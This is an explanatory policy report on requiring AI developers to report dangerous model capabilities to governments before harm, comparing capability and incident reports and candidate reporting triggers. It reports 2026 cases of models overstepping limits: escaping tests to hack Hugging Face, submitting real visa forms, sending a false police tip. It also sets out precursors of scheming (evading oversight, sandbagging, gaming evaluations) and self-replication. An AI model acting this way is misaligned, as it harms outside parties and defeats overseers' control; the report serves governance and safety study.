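# Forward-looking capability reporting: telling governments what AI models can do before harm occurs

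## What does it mean to report a capability before it causes harm?

Forward-looking capability reporting means telling a government body what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or will probably soon be able to do, before anyone has used that ability to cause harm. Suppose a company is partway through training a new model. Its engineers run security tests on an unfinished copy, which breaks into well-defended software that the company's earlier models could not get into. The company has not announced the model or given customers access to it. No attack has taken place, so there is no incident to report, and nobody outside the company knows that such an attack has become possible.

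Something close to this happened in early 2026 at Anthropic, a US developer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on February 24. Testing showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The public learned of it six weeks later, on April 7, though Anthropic says in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that it briefed senior US officials before the launch.

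### Basic concepts

A model of this kind is a large program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, or weights, which the developer adjusts by training it on vast amounts of text and other data. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined the term more narrowly as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They wrote "could" because many of their proposed practices apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They suggested training computation of around 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as a rough first way to identify such models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone, with no computation figure, because the boundary moves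 with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give to models.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can or tends to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, began by questioning models in a chat window. It moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, which are small hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text, and then to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range with 32 steps and about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The ranges have since become harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised a network with stronger security controls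 and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, although the testers had switched off their cyber safeguards. A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because better prompts, tools or further training often bring out more of a model's ability, which specialists call elicitation.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a law requires action. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper about a possible government-led effort to build very powerful AI, calls these levels "tripwire capabilities". When a model crosses one, the developer may have to inform an internal board or a government, add safeguards, or halt development.

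Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes this use as increasingly common, with developers using highly capable models for AI research itself under limited outside oversight. Internal use is also the main reason a developer knows about a new ability first. Until release, the weights stay on computers the company controls, and only people with its permission can run the model. The company can also test copies of the model saved during training, so signs of a new ability may appear well before the model is finished.

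### Three kinds of capability report

In a capability report, a developer tells a government body that a model has, or will probably soon have, a specified ability that could cause serious harm. The developer sends the report whether or not harm has occurred. When people talk about reporting a "feature", they mean something the model can do, rather than a product function such as voice input. Reports differ in how much the developer knows when writing them.

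A report on an observed capability describes what evaluations have already shown. In the opening case, the company could state which software the model broke into, how often it succeeded and with what tools. This kind of report has the strongest evidence but leaves the least time to act, because the model already exists and someone could steal it.

A report on an emerging capability is based on precursors, the simpler abilities that the dangerous one requires. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, distinguishes two abilities that an attacker needs: finding a weakness in a program and developing an exploit for it. If a model reliably finds weaknesses but fails to exploit them, its developer could report this without claiming to know when the model will succeed.

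A report on a forecast capability describes something that no test has shown even in part. The developer infers it from past trends or from the size of a planned training run. For example, in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. A developer could extend such a trend to estimate when a planned model should be able to carry out an attack of a given length. But Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A government relying on either forecast would have expected those models' abilities later than they came.

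### The argument for reporting

The case for telling a government early has four premises:

1. Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly.
2. Developers see them before anyone else does.
3. Defenders, meaning the agencies, companies and others able to reduce the harm, need time.
4. A later developer will probably reproduce the ability, and more cheaply.

If all four hold, a developer that stays silent is using up time that defenders cannot get back.

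Anderljung and colleagues support the claim about surprise by noting that particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved quite suddenly, while a model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add data and computation. The paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. A simpler reason to expect surprises is that dangerous abilities can be by-products of useful ones. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity as a direct result of its broader skill with code. A company trying to build a model that is better at programming can therefore end up with one that is capable of hacking. Users also discover abilities after release, as when they found that simply asking a model to reason step by step made it perform much better.

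However, "unexpectedly" is a slight overstatement. Anderljung and colleagues themselves listed offensive hacking among the likely dangers in 2023, and AISI was already tracking it. The surprise was the timing. The argument still holds, because a government may know that some model will one day be able to break into well-defended systems without knowing that one can do so now.

Before release, developers are usually the first to see what a model can do, because they control its weights. The few exceptions are mostly cases where the developer chooses to share access, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations. After release, developers are less likely to see an ability first, because millions of users try things that no laboratory thought of. Even a company that controls a model may learn of a dangerous ability late, or from somebody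 else, if its tests are weak.

The need for time is easiest to see in software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which a freely downloadable model, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

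The premise that others could reproduce the capability matters because otherwise a developer could deal with the danger alone by keeping the model locked up. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that others commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. In one of their examples, DeepMind had a better model than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 was announced. In another, users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online within a week of its limited release. They warned that these cases were not necessarily typical.

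Better measurements now exist, at least for hacking. They compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. The distinction matters to defenders because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and nobody can recall it. AISI, its US counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* have each estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds a comparison on newer, better-protected ranges.

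| Who measured | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | the best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
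| AISI, newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights public in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 5 months |

The followers were cheaper too. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Real costs may differ, since AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. Rivals with closed models can be even closer behind. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already finalising a similar model, according to a source in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The premise is therefore well supported for hacking, but AISI cautions against applying its result to other abilities, and a model's general score is a poor guide to whether it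 can help someone make a pathogen.

These delays allow a rough estimate of the lead time, the interval between a report and the moment when someone could use the capability to do harm. If *d* is the period between discovery and public announcement, and *g* is the further delay until a comparable open-weight model appears, then defenders who learn of the capability from the announcement have a lead time of *g*, while those who learn of it on the day of discovery have *d + g*. If *d* is six weeks, as with Mythos Preview's internal use, and *g* is four to seven months, an immediate report lengthens the lead time by between a fifth and about a third. The gain grows with every month that a company keeps a model in internal use. The estimate doesn't hold if the model is stolen, because a stolen copy can give an attacker the capability before any announcement.

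The premise about defenders is the weakest of the four when the report goes to a government. Patching does take time, but the argument also requires that the notice reach people who can act on it and that they can do something useful in the extra weeks. The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, where a developer gave software makers direct access to the model, which is a different and more powerful kind of help than a notice to an agency. Where patching is the bottleneck, the speed at which maintainers can work also limits how much a warning helps. For dangers that have no patch, such as help with designing a biological weapon, it is much less clear what a defender would do with two more months.

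### From the 2023 proposals to "The Closing Window"

Anderljung and colleagues started with regulators rather than defenders. They treated reporting as a way to give regulators "visibility", reasoning that a regulator who does not understand an industry will regulate the wrong things. Companies might disclose information voluntarily or under a legal duty, and audits and whistleblower protections would complement those disclosures. They also worried about leaks, so they wanted governments to collect only clearly necessary information and show it to few people.

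In the same year, Mulani and Whittlestone turned the general idea into a scheme for the UK in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They argued that the government could not see advances coming and so made policy in a rush after each launch, a problem they called the "foresight gap". They proposed a voluntary "training run report", which a company would send before training, update during training, and complete before and after release. Ideally the government would have it at least a month before training began and again a month before release. The report would cover the computation used and the results of all evaluations, including tests for cyber-offence and weapon design. One policy manager and two technical experts would read it and advise the rest of government.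 They recognised that such a scheme might discourage companies from running tests that could reveal risks, and suggested assurances about how officials would use the information, perhaps with protection from liability.

Later proposals changed who the reports were for and how much was compulsory. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) focused on defenders, aiming to give them "maximal time to respond". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would begin with a duty to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. This could expand to compulsory risk assessments and eventually to official approval before training.

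*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an August paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the most demanding version. Barnett worries that governments may one day want to restrain AI development and find that they no longer can. One of his five recommendations calls, at a minimum, for whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware. A further option is to station inspectors permanently inside companies, as in nuclear regulation. Without such visibility, he argues, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

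Barnett's purpose requires earlier notice than patching software does. Nobody can yet verify that a company has deleted every copy of a model, so by his account, once tests have found a catastrophically dangerous ability, a report would come too late to prevent the worst of the problem, and the warning would have to come before training. Yet Barnett also holds that nobody currently knows what capabilities a system will have before it is trained, which is why he urges governments to act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. On this view, a report on a current model is most useful as evidence about the next model's capabilities.

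## How does a capability report differ from an incident report?

An incident report gives notice that a specified harmful or unauthorised event has happened, while a capability report does not depend on such an event. Barnett's *The Closing Window* recommends that companies be required to report both capabilities and incidents, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the US Congress, also covers both.

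### Six points of comparison

| | Capability report | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A test result, a precursor or a forecast | An event |
| Evidence | Success rates in evaluations, trends over time | Logs, transcripts, traces on the affected systems |
| Start of the clock | When the evidence for the ability is strong enough | When the event happens, or when someone discovers it |
| Fault | Usually nobody's | Often the developer's, a tester's or an attacker's |
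| What the recipient can do | Prepare defenders before anyone uses the ability | Contain the damage, help those affected, prevent a repeat |
| Risk of disclosure | Attackers and rivals learn what is possible; the warning may be wrong | Lawsuits and penalties; attackers learn of flaws that victims have not fixed |

Capability reports and incident reports provide different kinds of evidence. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that academic researchers built from real software flaws and published in May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 of the flaws (about 17%) into working exploits, and GPT-5.5 did so for 120 (about 13%). An official can learn from these results roughly how capable the models are, but not who is in danger or when. An incident report can name a victim,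 a date and a sequence of actions, all of which an investigator can check.

An incident also has a date, even if people learn of it late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did during tests, and found three cases in which they had broken into outside systems. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and staff did not find a fourth case, from January, until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have started about seven months after the January incident. A capability may have no clear date at all, because it can improve gradually during training, and better elicitation can reveal one that a model has had for months. Somebody therefore has to decide how much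 evidence of a capability is enough to start the deadline.

Finding a dangerous ability in a model doesn't mean the developer did anything wrong, whereas incidents more often involve a mistake, though several parties may share it. Anthropic's four cases all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

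A candid incident report can be used to blame the company that wrote it. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such a report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those facts help to prevent the next incident, but they could be just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A capability report carries less of this risk at first because nobody has been hurt, but if harm follows, it becomes proof that the company knew about the capability. The more immediate danger is a leak, because attackers would learn from it that the capability exists and which company to steal it from.

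### Hazards, vulnerabilities and near-misses

Several established terms lie between an ability and a harmful event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many governments borrow, defines one of them, the AI hazard, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). A hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. An incident involves actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property. A dangerous capability counts as a hazard if the mere existence of a model is a "circumstance". But the term also covers much that does not depend on a model being capable, such as a badly configured medical chatbot.

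A software vulnerability is a flaw in a particular system that someone could exploit, while the capability to find such flaws is a property of the model. Once a maintainer fixes a vulnerability, no attacker can exploit it in the updated software, but the model can still find others. A company whose model breaks into an operating system therefore has flaws to report to whoever maintains the system and a capability to report to a government.

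A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but foreseeably could have. Some writers count near-misses as incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), for example, use a working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that includes both events that caused harm and events that could have. They note that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025.

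In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more precise terms in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, meaning models that can use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. It uses the US administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI).

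The agencies say a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The policies may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An occurrence can be a control incident even if it affects no one outside the company. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident "but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

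The agencies also distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, which US law already defines. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, while in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, but a control incident need not involve hacking. For example, an agent might make an unauthorised payment or move machinery in a way nobody approved.

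The model from this report's opening case illustrates these terms. Its ability to break into well-defended software is a capability, and each flaw it exploits is a vulnerability. If the company connects the model to the internet with poor monitoring, that is a hazard. If the model then attempts a forbidden connection and a firewall stops it, that is a control near-miss. If the connection succeeds, it is a control incident, and if the model goes on to enter another firm's server, it is also a cybersecurity incident. If a criminal had told the model to enter the server, the intrusion would still be a cybersecurity incident, but not a control incident, because the model would have been following instructions.

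None of the ten practices deals with an ability that an agent has not used. The closest is to design security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. This is sensible advice for a company's security team, but a government cannot learn from it which models have gained which abilities.

### Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response

Five months before that guidance, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made different distinctions. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. This exchange runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting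 is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets defined criteria, generally because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it, often under pressure and with incomplete information.

The Forum places capabilities under information sharing. It gives the example of a developer that voluntarily briefs a regulator on a new capability or on early findings from its own testing. The Forum's members have also agreed to exchange three categories of information with one another: vulnerabilities, threats, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or offensive hacking.

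The Forum's scheme links when a notice is sent to whether it is required, but these questions are better kept separate. Under the scheme, notices before an event are mostly voluntary, while those after it may be compulsory. But the law could also require a one-way capability report to a named authority once a model reaches a defined threshold. That report would share almost every feature of an incident report, but would be due before any incident had occurred.

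The Forum argues that early warnings should stay voluntary because companies will share less if sharing can lead to penalties, and because very broad duties produce so many reports that officials overlook the important ones. Both are real problems, although the companies that would bear a compulsory duty are members of the Forum. These problems are at least as good a reason for a narrow, well-defined duty as for no duty. The Forum also warns against assuming that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond, and this applies equally to capability reports.

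### Three events of 2026

Real cases show how much a capability report could have contributed. Each case is clearer if we separate what a model can do when someone tries to get it to (an ability) from what it does unprompted (a tendency).

In the first case, Hoefer describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and nineteen to August. All were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them when the episode came to light.

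An earlier capability report could have listed the model's ability to complete and submit web forms. This would have been accurate but useless, because many harmless products can do the same and no sensible threshold would include it. The report would have needed to describe a tendency Anthropic calls "persistence," in which a model that cannot finish a task as set may work around the obstacle when it ought to stop. Prompt incident reporting would have helped more. If someone had noticed the application in May and changed the test, the nineteen in August might not have followed.

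Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted the false police tip on July 18. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. Police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

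This incident again involved no unusual ability, and a regime limited to frontier models might not have covered this model. The tendency also differed from the one in the visa case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, so whether this was a control incident depends on the word "implicit" in the federal definition. Most people would probably agree that a ban on sending invented evidence to the police was implicit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases of this kind the company had found so far had minimal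 real-world impact, and that it had notified each government agency involved.

The Hugging Face intrusion was more serious, and in this case the models' ability did matter. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into some of its systems. It did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a highly capable research model that it used only internally, working alongside another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for a test of the models' full hacking ability. It describes the intrusion as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

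OpenAI could not have reported the results of that evaluation in advance, because the intrusion happened during the evaluation, but it could have sent a forecast. The ExploitGym results, which had appeared two months earlier, showed that GPT-5.5 could already exploit many real flaws, so a stronger successor was likely to exploit more. Officials would have learned from such a forecast that OpenAI was about to test a model capable of a serious intrusion. They would not have learned that the model would leave its test environment and attack an outside company, because that depended on the model's tendencies and on weak containment. Knowing about both the capability and the risk of escape might have led OpenAI, or an official reading the report, to insist on stronger isolation before the test began.

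Tendencies can be measured, although doing so may be hazardous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. The figure applies to one model in one set-up, but a report could include this sort of number next to a success rate, and it would have been more relevant to the visa case than any measure of skill.

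### Why incident reports cannot warn of a first event

Suppose a harmful event happens on day *E*, someone discovers it *D* days later, and the developer notifies the government *N* days after that. An incident report then arrives on day *E + D + N*. Neither delay can be negative, so the report never arrives before the event, however strict the deadline. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ), which makes *D* 72 days and *N* nine or ten. The police called the delay unacceptable, but even instant detection would have brought the warning no earlier than the event itself. If tests reveal the ability on day *C*, a capability report gives advance warning whenever *C + N* is earlier than *E*.

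This would matter little if small events reliably came before large ones. Events in 2026 give that view some support. Johnson (2026) recounts in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the October guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Governments learned a good deal from these events, which did less harm than a deliberate attack on a hospital or a power grid might have caused.

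But the pattern depends on circumstances that will not always hold. The models were acting inside developers' tests, so the developers had records to search. Even so, Johnson reports, many of the companies' researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. A criminal who uses a model to attack somebody has a strong reason to hide it. And some dangers may have no mild first instance. A person who uses a model to help produce a contagious pathogen might give no sign of it until people fall ill.

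### Does near-miss reporting close the gap?

A natural reply is to make developers also report near-misses, which are much more common than serious accidents. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of Wei and Heim's paper, cites hospital studies in which 82% of safety events caused no injury and fewer than 1% caused a serious one. Hoefer adds that a collection of near-misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than only what failed once in an accident.

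The Hugging Face case supports this reply. According to OpenAI's report, agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and compromised an internal system in early July, causing an outage. Under the October definitions, the July event looks like a control incident, which doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company, and the May activity could at least be considered a near-miss. If OpenAI had recognised and reported what happened in May, officials would have had about two months' notice that something was wrong with the containment of these tests. This warning would have been based on how the models actually behaved, which benchmark scores could not have shown.

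Near-miss reporting still leaves out the cases where capability reports are most needed, because a near-miss requires that something started to go wrong. When a tester asks a model to find flaws in an operating system and it succeeds, nothing has gone wrong. The result may be the most important thing a government could learn that month, but under the federal definitions it is neither a control incident nor a near-miss, because the model did what its operator asked.

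The word "uninstructed" also excludes deliberate misuse. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a weapon and the model provides it, the model has followed an instruction. Other incident rules could cover such an event, but only after someone had made the attempt and someone else had noticed. It is also unclear whether near-miss reports would be compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would do the same, requiring companies to report only high-consequence events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure.

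One could instead define "incident" broadly enough to include test results. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) comes close to this. Under its proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system to the public, explaining why the system is safe enough. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that case, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. On a plain reading, if a developer claimed in its case that a model could not help to make a pathogen and a later test showed that it could, the test result would be an incident. This would turn some capability reports into incident reports, with a definite trigger and a short deadline. But a company that discovered the ability halfway through training, or during months of internal use, would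 not have to report it if it had not yet written a case.

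## What should trigger a report, and how early?

A duty to report before harm occurs needs a trigger that doesn't depend on an incident or on a company's decision to release a model. From earliest to latest in a model's development, the four candidates are a planned training run of a certain size, a forecast of the model's capabilities, a precursor capability found in tests, and a capability threshold reached. An earlier trigger gives defenders more time to prepare, but the evidence about what the model can do is weaker.

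### Planned training compute

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, based a reporting requirement on compute, the amount of calculation that a training run uses. Companies had to tell the US government when they planned to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order never required them to run particular evaluations or report particular capabilities.

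A compute trigger covers every very large training run, including one that produces an ability nobody thought to test for. The developer knows early how much compute it will use because it has to secure the chips, and officials can partly check the figure from outside. For example, satellite images often show a large computing cluster's power supply (Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*).

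The trigger misses capable models that were cheap to train. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported a training cost of $5.576 million and better results than GPT-4o on several benchmarks. Such a training run would fall far below the order's threshold. The trigger also misses ability gained after training by using more computation to run the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model's performance on simulated attacks was still rising at 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, the highest limit tested.

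Training compute is not even a good guide to which current models are most capable. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard and found that a model's release date explained about half the variation in the main factor underlying the scores. Training compute added little once release date was taken into account, although compute figures were available for only some models.

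A developer could avoid a compute trigger by planning a run just below the limit, or by dividing the work into several runs that it counts separately. "Effective compute", which also accounts for more efficient training methods, is a better proxy for capability, but the developer itself would have to estimate the adjustment.

### A forecast

Before training begins, a developer could also report what it expects the model to be able to do and whether the model is likely to approach a risk threshold. Belfield argues that this would add little work, because sixteen companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training and should already have such predictions.

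A forecast can warn of a danger before there is a model to steal or misuse. Officials could use the time to book evaluators and prepare cyber defences. Barnett wants governments to know about systems that can automate AI research before anyone develops them, and only a forecast could give them such a specific warning that early.

A reporting trigger based on forecasts misses capabilities that the developer did not predict. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), experts' estimates of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude, and capabilities can emerge abruptly. That disagreement does not establish how accurate developers' own forecasts are, but even an accurate method would be of little use if the developer did not report its results honestly.

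Forecasts are also the easiest trigger to avoid. A developer can predict too little, use vague language or make no prediction, and officials cannot easily tell a dishonest forecast from a mistaken one. Belfield proposes also collecting the planned dates, compute and dataset size. Scaling laws statistically relate compute and dataset size to a model's performance, so the figures should be roughly in proportion. If they are not, officials can ask why. This check could expose a forecast that was too low for a very large training run, but it would reveal little about a specific ability such as writing exploits.

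### A precursor found in tests

A report could also be due when tests during training reveal a precursor. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, built a reporting scheme on this idea at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour. They took inspiration from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could develop. Their "zoning taxonomy" works as follows:

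1. Experts choose a dangerous ability and agree on a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.
2. They list the "but for" skills, without which the dangerous ability is impossible. A thief who wants to empty a vault has to be able to pick locks. That takes skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work, and at a more basic level the thief has to be able to see or feel the vault.
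3. They put the skills in causal order, so that each depends on earlier ones.
4. They divide the sequence into zones according to how close each skill is to the red line.
5. Developers report each skill as soon as their internal tests reveal it, before release. The closer the zone is to the red line, the more strictly the recipient protects the information.

Pistillo and Stix think that existing rules require information too late, including the EU's two-week deadline for notifying officials of "high impact capabilities".

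They illustrate the taxonomy with scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The precursors run roughly in this order:

| Stage | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about itself, achieve goals, and reason that others can affect it and may oversee it |
| 2 | Reason that its goals differ from other people's and that it could pursue them covertly |
| 3 | Reason that discovery would make success less likely, and that it needs to evade or weaken oversight |
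| 4 | Achieve goals covertly, hide its abilities ("sandbagging") and pretend in tests to share its developer's goals |
| 5 | Do the same under strong oversight |
| 6 | Game evaluations without anyone noticing |

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) stresses that this is an example and not a complete list, but it still gives a good reason to report early. Sandbagging appears at stage 4, so as a model approaches the red line, its developer's tests may stop showing how close it is. A trigger at stage 1 would be useless, though, because every current frontier model can achieve goals and reason about itself to some degree. Reports would be useful at stages 2 and 3.

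Some causal links are also stronger than others. A model cannot reason about undermining oversight unless it can work out that oversight exists. But a model might hide an ability in tests because its training happened to reward poor answers, without any of the reasoning in stages 2 and 3.

A developer could avoid a precursor trigger by not running the tests, by making little effort to elicit capabilities, or by disputing whether a result counts. To limit such disputes, Pistillo proposes that national or international standards bodies draw up a common list of precursors. He acknowledges that capabilities may emerge too fast to classify, that experts may never agree, that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to produce a standard, and that making existing thresholds more precise might be easier. But he argues that developers could begin with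 the precursors they already agree on, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, and leave standards bodies to refine the list.

### Do real capabilities break down this neatly?

Hacking is the best test because researchers have divided it into steps that a program can check. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 now-patched flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It divides writing an exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers. At the top tier, the attacker can run any code within V8.

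*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results that support the idea of a causal order. All the models could trigger the flaws. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the next steps, inside the sandbox that limits the damage a flaw can do. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox, and it reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that tier in the standard set-up, though one did so twice with proprietary tools.

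But the steps came too close together to give much warning. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and began using Mythos Preview internally the same month. A precursor report sent on the day Opus 4.6 was released would have arrived less than four weeks before the company had the far more capable model. The report also could not have used ExploitBench, which did not yet exist. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic released its Mythos Preview results, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model.

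Models can also find ways around a step that looks essential. In the ExploitGym benchmark, a model is supposed to use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview retrieved the text in 226 tasks, but it used a different flaw in 69 of them. Opus 4.6 retrieved it in 36 tasks and used a different flaw in 21. A list of "but for" skills can therefore miss routes that its writers don't know about.

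Other abilities have several parallel requirements instead of a single sequence. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks, measures whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. It covers obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and staying in operation. The five models tested, which were at the frontier at the time, could rent cloud computers and write self-spreading programs, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. No single zone describes a model with that mixture of strengths and weaknesses. AISI, which developed the tests, infers that a model probably cannot replicate itself if it cannot do all the component tasks, but does not claim that a model that passes them all can.

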